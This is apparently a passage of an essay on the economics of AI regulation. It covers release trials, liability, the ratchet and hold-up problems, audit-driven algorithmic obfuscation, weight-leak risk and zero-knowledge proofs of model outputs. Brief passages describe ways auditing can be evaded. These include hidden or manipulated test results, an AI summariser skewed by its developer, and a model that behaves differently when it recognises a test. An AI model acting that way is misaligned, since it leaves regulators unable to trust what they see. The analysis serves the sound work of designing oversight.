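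In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer would voluntarily run a limited trial if it expected to suffer enough of the harm itself, though it would often choose a larger trial than society wants. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of a Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as the kind of trial the model predicts.

They contrast their problem with Baron and Myerson's, in which a menu of terms gets the firm to reveal what it already knows. A trial instead produces information that nobody has yet. In their view, liability for actual damage works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. Trials and approval are better when beliefs differ widely or when courts can't measure the harm or collect the damages. They use this to interpret the difference between Europe's rules and the American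 reliance on lawsuits. That difference became less sharp in June 2026, the month after the date on their paper, when the US government restricted Anthropic's models by order.

The conclusion depends on what the model includes. An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) under the same title, found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured testing combined with liability. In that version everyone shared the same beliefs, and the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm. A regulator that only approved or rejected finished algorithms did not reduce the incentive to build overly risky ones. The 2026 version starts with an algorithm that already exists, so it leaves out this incentive, which an AI developer still has when deciding what to train next.

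The 2026 version also evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the cap needlessly delays a useful product. The version also assumes that both sides see the trial results. A developer that could hide or manipulate them would bring back the problems that inspections are meant to solve.

Finally, a trial is useful only if the regulator can act on the result. When a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the model is to allow algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest, without a trial. Publishing an AI system's weights is an irreversible release, because the developer can't take back the copies.

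## How more access can make the outcome worse

In the examples so far, the regulator has usually gained from the extra information that trials, inspections and tests provide. But more information can also hurt a regulator, unlike someone who decides alone, who can't lose from a better signal by the easy half of Blackwell's result. The developer chooses what to test, build and write down before the regulator looks, and it makes those choices with the regulator's access in mind. The regulator could ignore what it sees, but it may be unable to convince the developer that it will.

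### News that arrives before a bargain

Information can leave a whole group worse off even if nobody is trying to outwit anyone. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this with an example in which people own claims to corn. Each claim pays out in only one of two future states, such as good or bad weather, and everyone starts with claims to 200 units in the first state and 80 in the second. If only one person learns which state is coming, they can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy more of the others, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

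A public announcement can do harm when people start with different claims. If one farmer's crop grows only in a wet year and another's only in a dry one, and both dislike risk, they will agree beforehand to share whatever grows. But if a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer it favors has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

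He gave two qualifications. If people can still change what they produce, the announcement helps them produce the right thing, and this gain may outweigh the lost insurance. If they have already traded when the news arrives, they have no reason to object to it.

The release game leaves this effect out because it assumes that both sides care only about their average payoffs. A real developer might also care about risk. Before an examination, it could perhaps buy insurance against a blocked release, but no insurer would sell it cover after a bad result. This is a reason to arrange the insurance before the examination rather than to skip the examination.

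### When the other side expects the knowledge

Bergemann and Morris (2016) give the standard comparison for games in general in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. They divide a game into a *basic game* and an information structure. The basic game contains the actions, the payoffs, the possible states and the odds of each, so it includes the release game's payoff table and starting belief of 0.7. They then work out which outcomes are possible if the players see at least the signals in the information structure. Under their ordering, which extends Blackwell's to several players, more information leaves fewer possible outcomes.

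*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a mediator who recommends an action to each player. A player follows the recommendation only if it is in their interest given everything they know, so a player who knows more is harder to steer. In the release game, a regulator that starts with no signal could average anything from 0.80 to 2.80, depending on what evidence reaches it. One that already knows the system's type gets 2.80 whatever else it sees.

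The regulator loses nothing from more access when it alone has a decision to make, because access removes only outcomes it liked less. But if the other side also has a decision to make, more access may remove the outcome the regulator preferred.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a small example with a defender, an attacker and an AI system that wants to help the defender. There are two equally likely states, A and B. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses left or right at the same time. In each cell the defender's payoff comes first:

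| Defender | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is wrong half the time, so the defender declines. The attacker's best reply is to go right, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose the AI sees the state and can tell the defender privately. It will always do so, because a correct guess is always worth 1 more to the defender than declining. The attacker expects this and goes left. The defender guesses correctly but gets only 2. The attacker gets 1 in both cases, so nobody gains from the defender's loss.

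The defender does worse because the attacker knows the AI is there. If the attacker didn't know, it would still go right, and the defender would get 4.

If the AI could bind itself to stay silent before seeing the state, the defender would decline to guess, the attacker would go right, and the defender's payoff would return to 3. The attacker wouldn't believe a mere promise of silence, because if it did and went right, the AI could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the promise.

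In a second example from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack. Adding an AI that can only make verifiable public announcements lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. The AI announces strength whenever the defender is strong, which prevents an attack, so the attacker takes silence as proof of weakness and makes a major attack. The same unravelling earlier let a regulator learn everything from developers' disclosures, but here it hurts the side whose information is revealed.

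Both games are invented examples that show such a loss is possible but not how common it is. The case against wider access in AI regulation rests on four more specific arguments about what developers would do in response.

### A developer that would rather not know

At the starting belief of 0.7, the developer wanted a perfect test because the test raised its average payoff from 5 to 7. If the starting belief is instead 0.9, perhaps because the developer's earlier systems were safe, an untested system gets full release, which is worth 10 to the developer and 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 to the regulator. With a perfect test and open results, the regulator blocks the one system in ten that is hazardous. This raises the regulator's average payoff to 3.6 but lowers the developer's to 9, so the developer won't test if it has the choice.

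The argument holds only if the developer controls whether the test happens, the regulator sees the result, and the starting belief is at least 0.875. A good result could improve the developer's terms if the belief were lower, but from 0.875 up the developer already has the best terms available. A test result can then only make them worse, so the developers that regulators trust most have the least reason to test.

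So far, access has neither helped nor harmed the regulator, which gets 2.0 with or without it. Access can do harm only if the developer already had its own reason to test. Suppose that releasing a hazardous system would cost the developer 8 in lawsuits and lost customers, and that it could repair a known hazard for 3. If its results stay private, the developer tests, repairs the hazardous systems and averages 9.7, compared with 9.2 if it doesn't test. Every released system is then safe, and the regulator gets 4.0.

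If the regulator can see the test results, distrusts repairs, and blocks any system that has ever failed, testing is worth only 9 to the developer. The developer therefore stops testing, and the regulator's payoff falls to 2.0, half of what it was without access.

A legal duty to test removes the developer's choice over whether to test. In the version without repairs, the regulator then gets its 3.6. The duty has to bind the regulator too, because when the belief is 0.9 the regulator would rather release an untested system than block it, and a developer who knew this could refuse to test. The duty also has to specify the test, or the developer could choose one that every system passes, which would leave the belief at 0.9. In the version with repairs, it would be enough for the regulator to commit to judging the repaired system on its merits. The developer would then test voluntarily, and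 the payoffs would return to 9.7 and 4.0.

### Raising the bar after the investment

A second worry is that a regulator may raise its requirements when it sees that a developer has become better at safety. Factory managers in planned economies knew that beating this year's quota would bring a higher one next year, so they held back production. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled it in 1985. In the closely related *hold-up* problem, one side pays for an investment and the other then takes the gain in bargaining.

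Suppose that full release comes with a monitoring requirement that costs the developer 4, leaving it with 6. The developer could spend 1 on software that cuts the cost of the same monitoring to 1. If the regulator never learns of the saving, the developer ends up with 8. If the regulator sees it and raises the requirement until it costs 4 again, the developer ends up with 5. A developer that expects this won't buy the software, so it stays at 6 and the regulator gets the same monitoring as before.

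The argument assumes that the investment comes first, that the developer can't recover the cost, and that the regulator can change its terms afterwards. If the regulator can't change them, the problem disappears. For example, the regulator could publish a rule that it will stop raising the requirement once compliance costs the developer 2. The developer would then buy the software and get 7, and the regulator would get more monitoring than it has now. Once the software exists, the regulator will want to go back on the rule, so a statute or a fixed review date would be more convincing than a statement of intent.

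Hiding the investment is a poor substitute. In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, Gul (2001) studies a buyer who can invest in secret before bargaining with a seller who makes all the offers. If the seller can make new offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently. A seller who doesn't know how much the buyer has invested soon lowers the price enough for the buyer to recover the investment, but keeps the rest of the gain. If the seller makes only one offer, secrecy doesn't increase the total gain. Regulators tend to change their terms over months or years, which seems closer to the single-offer case.

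Secrecy also removes the reward for investments that pay off only if the regulator notices them. Suppose spending 3 on safer training raises the probability that a system is safe from 0.7 to 0.9. If the regulator can see the work, it allows full release and the developer nets 7. If it can't, the system stays under restricted release and the developer nets 2, less than the 5 it would get without the investment.

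Splitting the investment into steps may help when nobody can make a binding promise. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) describes a seller who would invest nothing if it had to invest all at once, but who will invest in shrinking instalments. The buyer pays for each instalment because it would otherwise lose the next. *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004) lets both sides keep investing until they agree on terms, and finds that hold-up need not reduce investment if both sides are patient enough. A regulator could similarly loosen a developer's terms a little after each safety improvement. This would suit a company that expects to release many models better than one racing to release its next.

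### Knowing why something went wrong

A threat to punish failure is more credible when the person making it can't find out why the failure happened. The economist Jacques Crémer made this argument about employers in 1995. An employer who sees only poor results will dismiss the worker, but one who can investigate may learn that the worker is good and was unlucky, and will then want to keep them. Workers who expect to be forgiven therefore have less reason to try hard.

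In AI regulation, a regulator might threaten to withdraw a system after a serious incident. Suppose that a careful developer has an incident with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.5. Care costs the developer 3, and it would lose 10 if its system were withdrawn. After an incident, 40% of systems turn out to be safe to keep in use. A regulator that can't tell which systems are safe gives each a 0.4 probability of being safe, which is below the 0.5 threshold for keeping it in use, so it withdraws them all. Because care lowers the probability of an incident by 0.4, it saves the developer 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, which is more than it costs.

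With full access to the developer's records, the regulator can identify the 40% and lets those deployments continue. Withdrawal now follows only 60% of incidents, so being careful saves the developer 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The developer therefore stops being careful, and incidents become five times as common.

This argument depends on the records showing the system's quality but not the developer's effort. If they also showed which developers had been careless, the regulator could punish carelessness directly, and better access would strengthen the incentive to be careful. Incident logs and internal messages might well show carelessness, so the argument seems weaker for outside-the-box access than for access to the weights alone.

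Even if the regulator can't observe effort, it can punish the developer separately from deciding whether to withdraw the system. In the example, a fixed fine of just over 1.5 after every incident, whatever the cause, makes care worthwhile for the developer again, and the regulator can still keep good systems in use. A fine is also a more credible threat than withdrawal, because collecting it doesn't deprive the public of a useful system. The regulator still has to resist pleas to waive the fine for developers that were merely unlucky.

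### Systems built to be hard to audit

The most developed argument of this kind about algorithms comes from Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*. In their model, a firm runs an algorithm that may harm the public without the firm intending it. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, meaning how easily people can identify misconduct in it, and how much effort to put into compliance. A regulator chooses how often to audit, and fines the firm if an audit finds misconduct. The firm minimises

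$$C(x) + \Psi(x,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

Here *x* is explainability and *p* is the probability that the algorithm complies. *C* is the cost of moving away from the algorithm's natural level of explainability in either direction, and Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the audit rate *m*, the chance η that an audit detects misconduct, and the fine *F*.

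Explainability helps the firm find its own faults, but it may also help the auditor find them. If explainability doesn't affect audits, the threat of an audit always leads the firm to invest in it. If it improves audits a lot and reduces the cost of compliance only a little, the firm makes its algorithm more obscure than it would without audits.

In an invented example, a firm has a 20% chance of misconduct and faces an audit rate of one half and a fine of 20. If explainability raises the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected fine rises from 0.60 to 1.60. The firm will invest in explainability only if this saves it more than 1.00 elsewhere.

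Lambin and Raizonville then ask what happens if the firm must disclose how explainable its algorithm is before the regulator decides whom to audit. The regulator may take explainability as a sign of good compliance and audit such firms less. At an audit rate of one quarter, the expected fine in the example would be 0.80, so a saving of just over 0.20 would justify the investment. Or the regulator may audit them more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. At a rate of 0.8, the expected fine would be 2.56, and the firm would need to save 1.96. Lambin and Raizonville call this second response regulatory opportunism. It outweighs the first, and disclosure reduces both explainability and compliance, when the fine is small and explainability greatly improves audits but does little to make extra compliance cheaper.

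They suggest changing the regulator's objective so that it has no reason to single out explainable firms. That would address the opportunism but not the original incentive to be obscure, since an explainable firm pays more fines even at a fixed audit rate. To remove that incentive, they propose a minimum standard of explainability or, failing that, no audits. They admit that explainability is hard to define and measure. They also note that their model puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and that requiring firms to prove their innocence would make explainability much more attractive.

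The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), keeps the warning that audits may encourage the spread of black-box algorithms. Neither version measures how often the conditions hold. For frontier AI, changing the model itself to frustrate auditors could also hurt the developer, which needs to understand its own system. Writing less down is much easier. A developer that expects inspectors to read its test records may move awkward discussions to meetings and stop keeping notes, so a right to read records should probably come with a duty to keep them.

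### Leaks and ways to limit them

Most of the harm in these four arguments comes from what the regulator is free to do with its access, and binding rules can prevent much of it. Rules can't undo a leak, so the security risk is an argument against access itself.

The release game gives a rough idea of how much leak risk would be acceptable. The internal examination described earlier raised the regulator's average from 1.20, with the behavioural test, to 2.00. The regulator blocks the quarter of all systems that are hazardous and fail the examination. If their weights leaked, people would use them anyway, causing a loss of 16 for each blocked system, or 4 averaged over all systems. An added leak probability of 20% would therefore cancel the gain of 0.80. But someone who stole a model could also remove its safeguards, so the real harm could be many times greater and the acceptable risk correspondingly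 smaller.

An examiner loses very little by working on the weights through an interface instead of receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues say such an interface permits every white-box technique they list, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. They also propose legal safeguards like those used in other audited industries.

Documents are harder to protect in this way, because a person who has read a trade secret can remember it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could read it and give the auditors a summary or analysis. The auditors would then have to trust the AI system, and a developer that supplied or configured it could influence what they learned.

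Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Developers may also exaggerate the need for secrecy. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

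Cryptography could in principle reduce the need for trust. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. It first publishes a *commitment*, a digital fingerprint of the model that it can't later match to a different one. It can then prove that a particular output came from that model. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues demonstrated this for language models with 13 billion parameters, using a system called zkLLM. Each proof took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 test answers would take about ten days on one machine, and frontier models are far larger.

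A proof of this kind could stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another, if someone also checked the outputs of the released system. It wouldn't show whether the model is safe, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues propose that the leading developers begin with pilot audits to make the higher assurance levels feasible.
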